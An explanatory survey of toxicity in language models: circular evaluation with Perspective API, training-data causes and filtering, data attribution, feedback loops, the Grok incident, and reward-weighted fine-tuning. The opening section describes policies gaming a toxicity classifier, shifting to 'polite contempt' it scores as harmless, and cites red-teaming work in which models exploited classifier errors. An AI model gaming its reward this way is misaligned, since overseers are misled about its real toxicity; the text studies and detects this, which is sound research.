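### When the reward and the grade come from the same classifier

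Unannounced updates affect any study that uses Perspective API. Reward-based training has an additional problem, which Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation. In the case of fine-tuning, it works like this:

1. The classifier scores a collection of prompts or training texts, and these scores determine which of them count as toxic.
2. During training, the policy writes continuations, and those with a low toxicity score get a high reward.
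3. After training, the same classifier grades the policy's new continuations.

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) trained a model on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using 1 minus the Perspective API score as the reward, then graded the model with the same API on 10,000 other prompts from that set. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) also took its reward for detoxification from Perspective API.

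The classifier's score is s = t + e, where t is how toxic people would find the text and e is the classifier's error. The policy can lower s by writing less toxic text, which lowers t, or by writing text whose toxicity the classifier underestimates, which lowers e. An evaluation that uses the same classifier counts both as progress.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A reference model writes harmless continuations 60% of the time, open insults 30% of the time, and politely worded contempt 10% of the time. Readers consider both the insults and the contempt toxic, but the classifier misses the contempt and even scores it slightly lower than the harmless text. The rule from the first section (multiply each probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale) gives the policy that training should end up with:

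| | Classifier's score | Reference model | Policy, β = 0.25 | Policy, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.05 | 60% | 83% | 23% |
| Open insult | 0.90 | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| Polite contempt | 0.02 | 10% | 16% | 77% |
| **Toxic according to the classifier** | | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| **Toxic according to readers** | | 40% | 17% | 77% |

Training with the stronger KL penalty (β = 0.25) reduces toxicity, but by less than the classifier's scores suggest. With the weak penalty, a difference of 0.03 between two scores was enough to produce a model that the classifier rates as perfect but readers judge to be nearly twice as toxic as before training.

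Policies exploit toxicity classifiers in practice. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained models to find prompts that elicit toxic responses. With a small RoBERTa classifier as the reward, models trained with two reinforcement learning methods learned to exploit its errors. Replacing it with Llama Guard, a larger safety classifier from Meta, reduced the problem. The mechanism is the same when the goal is to lower toxicity, but these results don't show how often exploitation happens in that case.

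### How to tell a real improvement from an exploited error

One check is to score the policy's outputs with a second classifier that was not used in training. If the improvement came from errors specific to the first classifier, most of it should disappear. This check is useful only to the extent that the two classifiers make different errors. Many open toxicity classifiers were trained on comments that Jigsaw released, with labels from a similar process, so they are likely to share some errors. In the polite-contempt example, a second classifier that also relies mainly on rude words would give the same false result.

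Human raters avoid this problem, and Quark, a training method covered in a later section, was evaluated with both human raters and the classifier. Which errors raters find depends on the texts they are given. Welbl and colleagues deliberately gave their raters many high-scoring continuations, which is an efficient way to find false alarms. But when a policy exploits the classifier, its toxic text gets low scores, so raters also need to read many low-scoring continuations.

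Researchers can also test the policy on text unlike its training prompts, such as conversations instead of partial sentences from the web. A policy that has learned to avoid abuse should still avoid it there, but a trick that depends on one kind of prompt may stop working. Testing on held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts is a weaker check because they come from the same source. The classifier may still miss the same kinds of toxicity on new prompts, so this test works best together with human ratings.

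### The end of Perspective API

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. They conclude that the service was never fit for such a central role, and that its errors compound when it is used both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the finished model. They explain that people used it anyway because it was free, fast and easy to use, and because it did better than academic hate speech classifiers in realistic tests, though all of them did poorly. They acknowledge that Perspective API attracts so much criticism partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about theirs.

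Some researchers still use the service by default. Zhang and colleagues chose it for their 2026 comparison of base models and assistants partly because of its established credibility. But Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old continuations with it, which was the remedy Pozzobon and colleagues recommended.

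To preserve a record of Perspective API's scores, Hartmann and colleagues used its last version between May and August 2026 to score 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. They released scores and identifiers for 5.9 million texts, but not the texts themselves. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective API on the same texts, but not to score what a new model writes.

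Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy, so a text's score will not drift over time. Amazon's *Toxicity*, a guide to its model evaluation tool, lists a version of Detoxify as the default and warns that the scores may be biased or unreliable. Detoxify was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions and largely shares Perspective API's definition of toxicity. Its documentation says that it rates swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18.

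*ExpGuard* (2026) describes two commercial moderation services. OpenAI's sorts text into categories such as hate and violence, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also assigns a level of severity, which Perspective API never did. But Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can change the model behind its service without changing the model name that users specify, so researchers who switch to it would again depend on a company's unannounced updates.

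Open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to check text against a written policy. Users can download them, keep using the same version and write their own definition of toxicity. Because the scores depend on that definition, scores from two studies that use the same model with different definitions aren't comparable.

The same goes for general-purpose language models used as judges. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tests how well such models can rate a comment as members of a particular group would, such as non-binary people. The paper varies how much guidance the model gets, providing definitions of five toxicity levels at one stage and three rated examples at the next. Such a judge can take the prompt and the target of a remark into account, which Perspective API could not. But others can repeat the measurement only if the study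 publishes the exact model, settings and instructions.

Hartmann and colleagues find no existing classifier that is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, or else calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. For reward-based training, it also makes sense to keep one classifier out of training and use it only for the final test.

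## What in the training data makes a model produce toxic text?

Toxic text in the training data makes a model more likely to write toxic text. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed only the training data. Filtering out toxic documents before training helps, but it has drawbacks and does not eliminate the problem. Identifying the documents responsible for a particular continuation is much harder, and ordinary safety classifiers are often better at finding harmful training examples than methods designed to trace outputs back to training data.

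It helps to separate three claims about cause:

- Models whose training data contains toxic text also write toxic text (association).
- Changing the data changes how much toxic text a model writes (intervention).
- A given document caused a given continuation (attribution).

Showing that abusive pages in the training data cause a model to produce toxic text requires different evidence from showing that the two are associated. Finding abuse in a corpus supports only the association, because the model might have written much the same insults without those pages.

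### How much toxic text the data contains

Gehman and colleagues scored the toxicity of two collections of about 8 million web pages each. In WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2, 4.3% of documents (roughly 340,000) had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums when it collected the pages. In the OpenWebText Corpus, an open copy of WebText and the source of the study's prompts, the share was 2.1%.

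At least 3% of the OpenWebText documents came from links on forums that Reddit banned or quarantined (hid from ordinary visitors). GPT-2's own data included at least 40,000 documents with links on the quarantined forum r/The_Donald and 4,000 with links on the banned forum r/WhiteRights. These are minimum figures because OpenAI's collection came without web addresses, so the researchers could only check documents that also appeared in OpenWebText. Pages linked on banned or quarantined forums had higher toxicity scores on average, though not all were toxic, since members also share ordinary news. News sites with poor records for accuracy also had a larger share of toxic pages.

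All these scores come from the 2020 version of Perspective API, which later turned out to overrate the toxicity of many harmless sentences, so the true shares of toxic text may well be lower.

Differences between models also fit the association. GPT-1 was the most toxic model in the 2020 study, and a sample of sentences from the 7,000 or so books in its training data also had high toxicity scores. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that books were the most toxic part of the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. But novels differ from web pages in many ways besides toxicity. They contain far more dialogue, which alone might make a model's continuations ruder.

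### The "Wikipedia" model was not trained only on Wikipedia

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues reported that a model they call CTRL-WIKI was nearly as toxic as GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. In one passage, they write that it was trained only on Wikipedia. If so, it seems that even very clean training data would barely reduce toxicity.

According to the appendix, CTRL's training data included Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books from Project Gutenberg, with a label in front of each text to mark its source. CTRL-WIKI is the same model with the Wikipedia label placed before the prompt. Because it was also trained on web pages, its toxicity doesn't show how toxic a model trained only on clean data would be.

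When the model wrote with no prompt, the Wikipedia label made its output clearly less toxic. With a prompt, the toxicity probability fell only from 50% with the web-links label to 44% with the Wikipedia label. This makes sense if the model uses both the label and the prompt to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Half a sentence from a page that Reddit users shared is strong evidence that the text isn't an encyclopedia article.

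### Further training on toxic or non-toxic text

Gehman and colleagues also intervened on the training data. They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on the 2% of OpenWebText documents with the lowest toxicity scores and another on the 2% with the highest, about 150,000 documents each. They trained a third copy further on a random sample in which every document was labeled toxic or non-toxic, then had it generate continuations after the non-toxic label.

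| Further training | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 48% | 88% | 33% |
| Non-toxic documents | 0.37 | 23% | 59% | 9% |
| Toxic documents | 0.69 | 77% | 96% | 93% |
| Random documents with labels | 0.49 | 44% | 84% | 26% |

The toxic and non-toxic copies started from the same parameters and trained on the same number of documents with the same settings. They predicted web text almost equally well, with perplexities of 18.5 and 18.6, compared with 18.0 for the original GPT-2. So the gap between 23% and 77% must come from the choice of documents. Training on the labelled random sample changed toxicity little, which suggests that extra training alone did not cause the drop in toxicity.

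However, the documents differ in more than toxicity. The least toxic 2% of the web is probably full of product descriptions and technical notes, and a model that shifts towards such topics would write fewer insults even if it had learned nothing about rudeness. The researchers also used the same classifier to choose the documents and grade the results, which may exaggerate the difference.

Each set was less than 2% of the size of GPT-2's original training data, yet it moved the toxicity probability by 25 percentage points or more. The text a model is trained on last can evidently have a large effect, which is encouraging for fine-tuning. But a toxicity probability of 23% is still high, and Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model can ever fully forget the toxic text from its earlier training.

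### Filtering before pre-training

If it is hard to make a model forget toxic text, developers could remove that text before training. Longpre and colleagues tested this on the web collection C4 by removing every document whose Perspective API score exceeded a cutoff. They pre-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the collection, then fine-tuned each model to answer questions on a range of subjects.

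| Documents removed | Text left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.7 |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text. They were also the worst at recognising toxic text after fine-tuning for that task, and they answered questions less well. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may be enough to explain the loss in question answering, but it can't be the full explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% improved the answers, and so did a separate filter that removed 27% of the text for low quality.

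The quality filter made the models more toxic. It favours text that resembles Wikipedia, books and selected websites, and books contain a lot of strong language. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore raise toxicity without noticing.

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. With everything included, the models' toxicity score on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts was 45.4%. Leaving out books lowered it to 43.5%, and leaving out OpenWebText to 42.1%. Leaving out Wikipedia, only about 2% of the data, raised it to 49.4%. Harmless text may therefore help reduce toxicity by giving the model other examples of how to continue a sentence. But each figure comes from a single training run, and differences of a few points could be due to chance.

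A better test of clean data than CTRL-WIKI comes from Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. In one version they removed every document containing a word from a list of banned words, and in another they removed every document that scored above 0.25 on the open classifier Detoxify. They replaced the missing documents with clean ones, so the amount of text stayed the same. These are the toxicity probabilities for a model with a billion parameters and 25 continuations per prompt:

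| Training data | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34% | 85% |
| No banned words | 26% | 64% |
| No documents above 0.25 | 20% | 51% |

Detoxify also graded the output, which should make the filter look more effective than it is. Even so, one in five harmless prompts led to a toxic continuation. Some abuse probably survived the filter, because a long article with one vile sentence can get a low toxicity score overall. A model may also be able to form insults from words it saw only in harmless contexts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

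The filter did little damage here. Perplexity on non-toxic text improved slightly, from 18.7 to 18.6, but accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 51% to 49%. These models are too small and too briefly trained to show whether a large model would lose knowledge.

Removing text from a training corpus can change a model because of what was removed or because the corpus is smaller. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates these effects well, although it measures social bias instead of toxic output. In its small training corpus, 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping them reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself contributed to the bias.

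Toxic passages in the training data can be rewritten instead of deleted. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this substantially lowered model toxicity but made the writing slightly worse. In the BabyLM experiment, however, bias fell surprisingly little when a large Llama model rewrote the toxic sentences, perhaps because the rewritten sentences contained Llama's own biases.

In practice, developers filter training data, usually alongside other measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content before pre-training and adding safety training afterwards. Developers can also build a reward into pre-training itself. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that this gave lower toxicity than fine-tuning in an early experiment with models of about 100 million parameters. Any filter that relies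 on a toxicity classifier will also tend to remove harmless text by and about minorities, because the classifier's own training data is biased.

For assistants, the effect of filtering that matters is the one after post-training, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit remains by then. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely disappeared after post-training. That experiment filtered out discussion of AI and tested for misaligned behaviour, so the result may not apply to toxic text.

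### Adding toxic data on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in the training data. They trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, until these made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained each model twice with different random seeds.

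The models trained with 4chan data wrote more toxic text at first, but less toxic text than the others once the researchers tried to make the models polite. The next table compares the model trained without 4chan posts to the one trained with 10%. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. The loss is for ordinary web text, so a rise in loss means the treatment damaged the model.

| Treatment | Clean data: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean data: ToxiGen | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: loss |
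|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 41.4 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction | 31.0 | 32.1 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 39.3 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 38.9 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 36.3 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 28.3 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 19.8 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

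The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is about how a network stores concepts. As text passes through the network, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. A concept such as toxicity seems to correspond roughly to a direction in that space. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

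Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so their product is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. Steering pushes the network's internal state away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, a push of 1 unit against toxicity also pushes 0.8 units against informality. An overlap of 0.4 would halve this side effect.

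To see what determines the overlap, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns, some of which they made rare. The rare patterns were more entangled than the others, but became less so as their share of the data grew. By analogy, a model trained on plenty of abuse may represent it in a direction less entangled with other features than a model trained on hardly any, which would make the abuse easier to suppress.

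The evidence in the larger models is weaker. The researchers didn't measure entanglement there, but trained simple classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the activity of individual attention heads. With 25% 4chan data, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, though more heads yielded especially accurate classifiers. This shows that toxicity is easier to detect from the activity of attention heads, but not that its direction overlaps less with other directions.

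The steering results also look less impressive when models with similar loss are compared. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give losses of 2.85 and 2.88, and their toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts is also similar, at 14.3 and 13.3. The 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen, the set of statements about minorities. The DPO result is more persuasive for fine-tuning, since toxicity more than halved on RealToxicityPrompts with almost no difference in loss. Supervised fine-tuning benefited much less.

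An attack test gave weak evidence in the same direction. Under strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With samples of that size, the 7.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues show that a base model's toxicity can be a poor guide to its toxicity after further training. Their claim to have definitively answered whether developers should filter toxic data is too strong for models of this size, trained on data from one very peculiar forum. The best share of toxic data for steering was near 10%, and they advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. A developer who plans no post-training should still prefer the clean data.

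### Can anyone trace an output to a document?

Suppose that a model writes an insult and someone asks which web page taught it to. One exact answer is to remove a page, train the model again from scratch and see whether the insult has become less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of pages. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training document x and a continuation c of prompt p, the formula is:

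Influence = −∇log P(c | p)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

∇L(x) measures how the loss on the document changes with each of the model's parameters, and ∇log P(c | p) measures how the log probability of the insult changes with them. The matrix H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse converts a little extra weight on the document into a change in the parameters. A large positive influence means giving the document more weight in training would make the insult more likely.

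Suppose a model has seen 1,000 sentences with the same opening, 30 of which end in an insult, and its only parameter sets the probability of an insult, now 3%. For one of the insulting sentences, the formula gives 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. Dividing this by the 1,000 sentences gives a predicted relative fall of 3.2% in the probability if that sentence is removed, from 3.00% to 2.90%. Retraining without the sentence gives exactly 29/999, which is also 2.90% when rounded.

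The estimate is right, but it does little to answer the question. No single sentence is responsible, because the model learns the same thing from 29 others. The insults that people most want to explain are usually common ones, which have thousands of sources.

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it for real networks. EK-FAC is a common approximation. Retraining is also an imperfect check, because training involves chance and two runs on identical data differ (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). The same paper finds that redundant documents and distractors make attribution less accurate.

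Coalson and colleagues tested influence functions directly. They computed each training document's average influence on a large set of toxic continuations, deleted the documents with the highest scores and retrained a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it lowered toxicity by 33% and made perplexity 21% worse. The Detoxify filter lowered the same model's toxicity probability by 46% without harming perplexity, though it had the advantage of replacing the text it removed.

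They found two reasons for the failure. Common words such as "the" and punctuation marks gave many harmless documents high scores, and a single score for a long document hides the few words that matter. Their own method, IF-Guide, therefore subtracts each token's influence on non-toxic continuations and selects about 2% of all tokens. During training it reverses the sign of the loss on those tokens, which makes the model less likely to produce them. For the billion-parameter model, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 34% to 3%, while perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2.

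This is a strong intervention, but it doesn't confirm the attribution, because training a model against abusive words would reduce abuse even if those particular occurrences hadn't contributed to it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between removing a document, reweighting it and replacing part of the data, and an estimate of the effect of one of these changes doesn't establish the effects of the others. They also note that Coalson and colleagues left open whether IF-Guide would outperform a low-compute classifier of toxic tokens once the compute needed to estimate influence is included.

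Other tests use planted data, so the researchers know which examples a method should find. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe responses to dangerous requests, such as refusals. The scores below summarise how well each method ranked the unsafe examples above the harmless ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01.

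| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of internal representations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS (gradient-based attribution), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC influence, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The refusals hardly affected the classifiers, while every other method in the table did much worse. A refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with the unsafe example, and attribution methods seem to respond to that similarity. The mistake is serious in practice because a developer who deletes the refusals removes the examples that teach the model to behave safely. Attribution still had some use, since the model became safer when the researchers removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained it.

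A newer method is far better at finding planted examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the 4chan study, compares training examples by the network's internal representation of the prompt and by how that representation would have to change to start the response. The researchers planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.5% to 100%. Of the 100 examples the method ranked highest, 99.6% were planted, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for standard influence functions.

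The planted set as a whole clearly caused the behaviour, and the method can find its members. But the harmless data was general instructions that look nothing like the harmful requests, which makes the planted examples easier to find. In the test by Jiao and colleagues, a method that also compares representations scored 0.99 under easy conditions and 0.59 once refusals were present. The new method's performance might drop similarly. Ordinary web abuse is even harder to trace because it is spread over millions of pages of pretraining data.

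Different attribution methods can trace the same output to different documents, so *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company facing a complaint about its data would have an obvious motive to do this. A claim that a particular page caused a particular output deserves little trust unless several methods agree and retraining the model several times without the page has the predicted effect.

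### When model output becomes training data

The web now contains text written by models, and later models train on it, which could make toxicity grow with each generation. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated this process in *Data Feedback Loops*, using RealToxicityPrompts. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 prompts with their human continuations. In each later round, they added 5,000 more prompts, 4,000 of them completed by the latest model, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on the larger collection.

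After 13 rounds, 14.5% of continuations were still toxic when the model sampled its words in the usual way. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the share fell to 11.5%. Toxicity stayed level or went down in this experiment, although the paper's introduction says that it amplifies.

If people finish a sentence with an insult 30% of the time, a good model that samples will do so about 30% of the time too, so its output leaves the proportion of abuse in the mixture unchanged. A model that always picks the most probable ending never picks the insult, so its output lowers that proportion. Favoring probable text can make other faults worse, however. With beam search, the average number of quotation marks per continuation rose from 2.5 to 5.7 because the model kept repeating them.

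Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on the drift. If each round adds m human examples and k from the model, and training never moves a property more than δ from its level in the training data, the total shift stays below δ · (m + k) / m. With 1,000 human and 4,000 model examples, that is five times δ. The initial model was already 8.5 points below the 23% toxicity of the human continuations, so the long-run limit is 42.5 points. That rules out very little, so the measured stability is more informative here than the theorem.

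The simulation leaves out how people choose which replies to post. Feedback should lower toxicity if users mostly post a model's harmless replies, but could raise it if they mostly share the outrageous ones.

### When the cause is an instruction

Toxic text can also have causes outside the training data. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the language model, which it said was independent of the model. It said that outdated instructions had made Grok prone to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours. xAI was explaining its own failure, so its account calls for some caution.

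If the account is right, the same model would not have produced the outburst without the instructions. They made abusive text a likely continuation, much as a toxic prompt does. But they could only bring out language the model had already learned to produce, so the training data was also a necessary cause.

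## How does reward-weighted fine-tuning work, and does its simplest form reduce toxicity?

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is ordinary training with the loss on each example multiplied by a weight that depends on the example's reward. In theory, this can remove nearly all toxic continuations. But in the most direct test on toxicity, it helped only slightly and made the models worse at other tasks, while a method that labels sentences as good or bad cut average toxicity by 92%. The weights in that test were mild, and stronger ones might do better, but newer work has mostly tested reward weighting on mathematics and question answering.

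### A weight on each example

Ordinary fine-tuning takes a collection of prompts p with continuations c and minimises the negative log-likelihood:

Loss = −Σ log π(c | p)

Here π(c | p) is the probability that the policy gives the continuation. Reward-weighted fine-tuning puts a weight w(c) in front of each term:

Loss = −Σ w(c) · log π(c | p)

An example with a weight of 0.1 contributes a tenth as much to the gradient as it would with a weight of 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1.

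Any positive weight pushes a continuation's probability up, so an insult with a weight of 0.1 gets a small push upwards. Its probability falls only because harmless continuations get bigger pushes and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

In the simplest version, the reference model writes all the continuations before training starts, a classifier scores them, and the policy trains on that fixed collection. Developers can do this with few changes to standard fine-tuning software, which is much of the method's appeal.

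### Linear weights

The most obvious weight is the reward itself. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, prove that this works, at least near the start of training. The goal is to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward of what the policy writes. For a single prompt, leaving p out of the notation, it is:

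V(π) = Σ π(c) · r(c)

The sum runs over all possible continuations. The samples come from the reference model π₀, so it helps to rewrite the sum in terms of π₀:

V(π) = Σ π₀(c) · u(c) · r(c), where u(c) = π(c) / π₀(c)

The ratio u(c) is 2 if the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write c. One could train on this expression directly, but the ratio for a long text is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become enormous, and a few examples can then dominate the training. The logarithm of u is much better behaved, and for every positive u:

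u ≥ 1 + log u

The two sides are equal only at u = 1. If no reward is negative, one can multiply both sides by π₀(c) · r(c) and add up:

V(π) ≥ Σ π₀(c) · r(c) · log π(c) + constant

The constant depends only on π₀ and r, so training can't change it. The rest of the bound is the reward-weighted log-likelihood of samples from the reference model. Fine-tuning with these weights therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every u is 1 and the bound equals the expected reward. If training then raises the bound by 0.1, the expected reward has risen by at least 0.1.

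The bound becomes less informative as the policy moves away from the reference model. At u = 10, 1 + log u is only 3.3. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose in practice. The proof also requires nonnegative rewards, so 1 minus the toxicity score works as a linear weight, but the negated toxicity score does not.

### Exponential weights

The older version of the idea comes from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands produce a desired movement. Their theory required positive weights, but their rewards had no lower limit, so adding a constant couldn't make them all positive. They used an exponential function to convert the rewards into positive weights, then fitted the controller to the weighted commands. In simulation, a three-joint arm learned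 to trace a figure eight after about two hours of training.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, give the form that later work on language models uses:

w(c) = exp(r(c) / β)

A small β makes the weights differ sharply, and a large β makes them nearly equal. To find the policy that these weights lead to, note that a sum of the form Σ a(c) · log π(c), with positive numbers a(c), is highest when π(c) is proportional to a(c). With samples from the reference model, a(c) is π₀(c) · exp(r(c)/β), so the target is:

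π*(c) = π₀(c) · exp(r(c)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same rule that the first section gave for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. To see why the two agree, solve the formula for the reward, r(c) = β · log(Z · π*(c) / π₀(c)), and put it into the penalised objective:

Σ π(c) · r(c) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is a constant. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the objective is highest when π = π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents that take several steps.

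Weighted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty share a target policy, π*, but minimise different divergences. Weighted fine-tuning minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which penalises the policy for giving too little probability to anything the target contains. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which penalises the policy for producing text that is unlikely under the target. A network that could represent the target exactly would learn the same policy with either method. A real network can only approximate it, and weighted fine-tuning will tend to leave some probability on every kind of continuation, including those it should drop.

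### A worked example

Suppose the reference model can continue a prompt in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.9. For the exponential weights, the reward is minus the toxicity score. At β = 1, the weights are exp(−0.02) = 0.98, exp(−0.1) = 0.90 and exp(−0.9) = 0.41. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.490, 0.271 and 0.081, and dividing these by their sum, 0.843, gives the β = 1 column below. The last two columns use linear weights (1 minus the toxicity score) and a filter that drops continuations with a score of 0.5 or more.

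| Toxicity | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Linear | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 58.1% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 21.2% | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 9.6% | 4.4% | 0.005% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Average toxicity | 0.220 | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.050 |

Filtering is reward weighting with only two weights, 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that doesn't. It removes the toxic continuation and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. Exponential weights with β = 0.1 reach a lower average toxicity, but only because they also favour a score of 0.02 over a score of 0.1.

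Linear weights are stricter than exponential weights with β = 1, giving the toxic continuation a weight of 0.10 rather than 0.41.

The lower bound is also conservative in this example. With linear weights, the expected reward rises from 0.78 to 0.93, but the bound guarantees only 0.89. Putting all the probability on the first continuation would give an expected reward of 0.98. Maximizing the bound can't produce this policy, because log π goes to minus infinity as the probability of any continuation with positive weight goes to zero.

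### Subtracting a baseline

Advantage-weighted regression, the method of Peng and colleagues, subtracts a baseline V from the reward before taking the exponential:

w(c) = exp((r(c) − V) / β)

The baseline V estimates the average reward for the prompt, and r(c) − V is the advantage. For a single prompt, subtracting V multiplies every weight by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the target stays the same.

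The baseline changes how much each prompt influences training. If β = 0.1 and a prompt's two continuations have toxicity scores of 0.6 and 0.9, their weights without a baseline are 0.0025 and 0.0001, while a harmless continuation of another prompt may have a weight of 0.8. The network would hardly train on the first prompt, although it has the most to learn there. With a baseline of −0.75, the weights are 4.5 and 0.22. The better continuation still has 20 times the weight of the worse one, but the network now trains on both. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial in robot control and simulated movement. They also capped the weights, because an occasional huge one can destabilise training.

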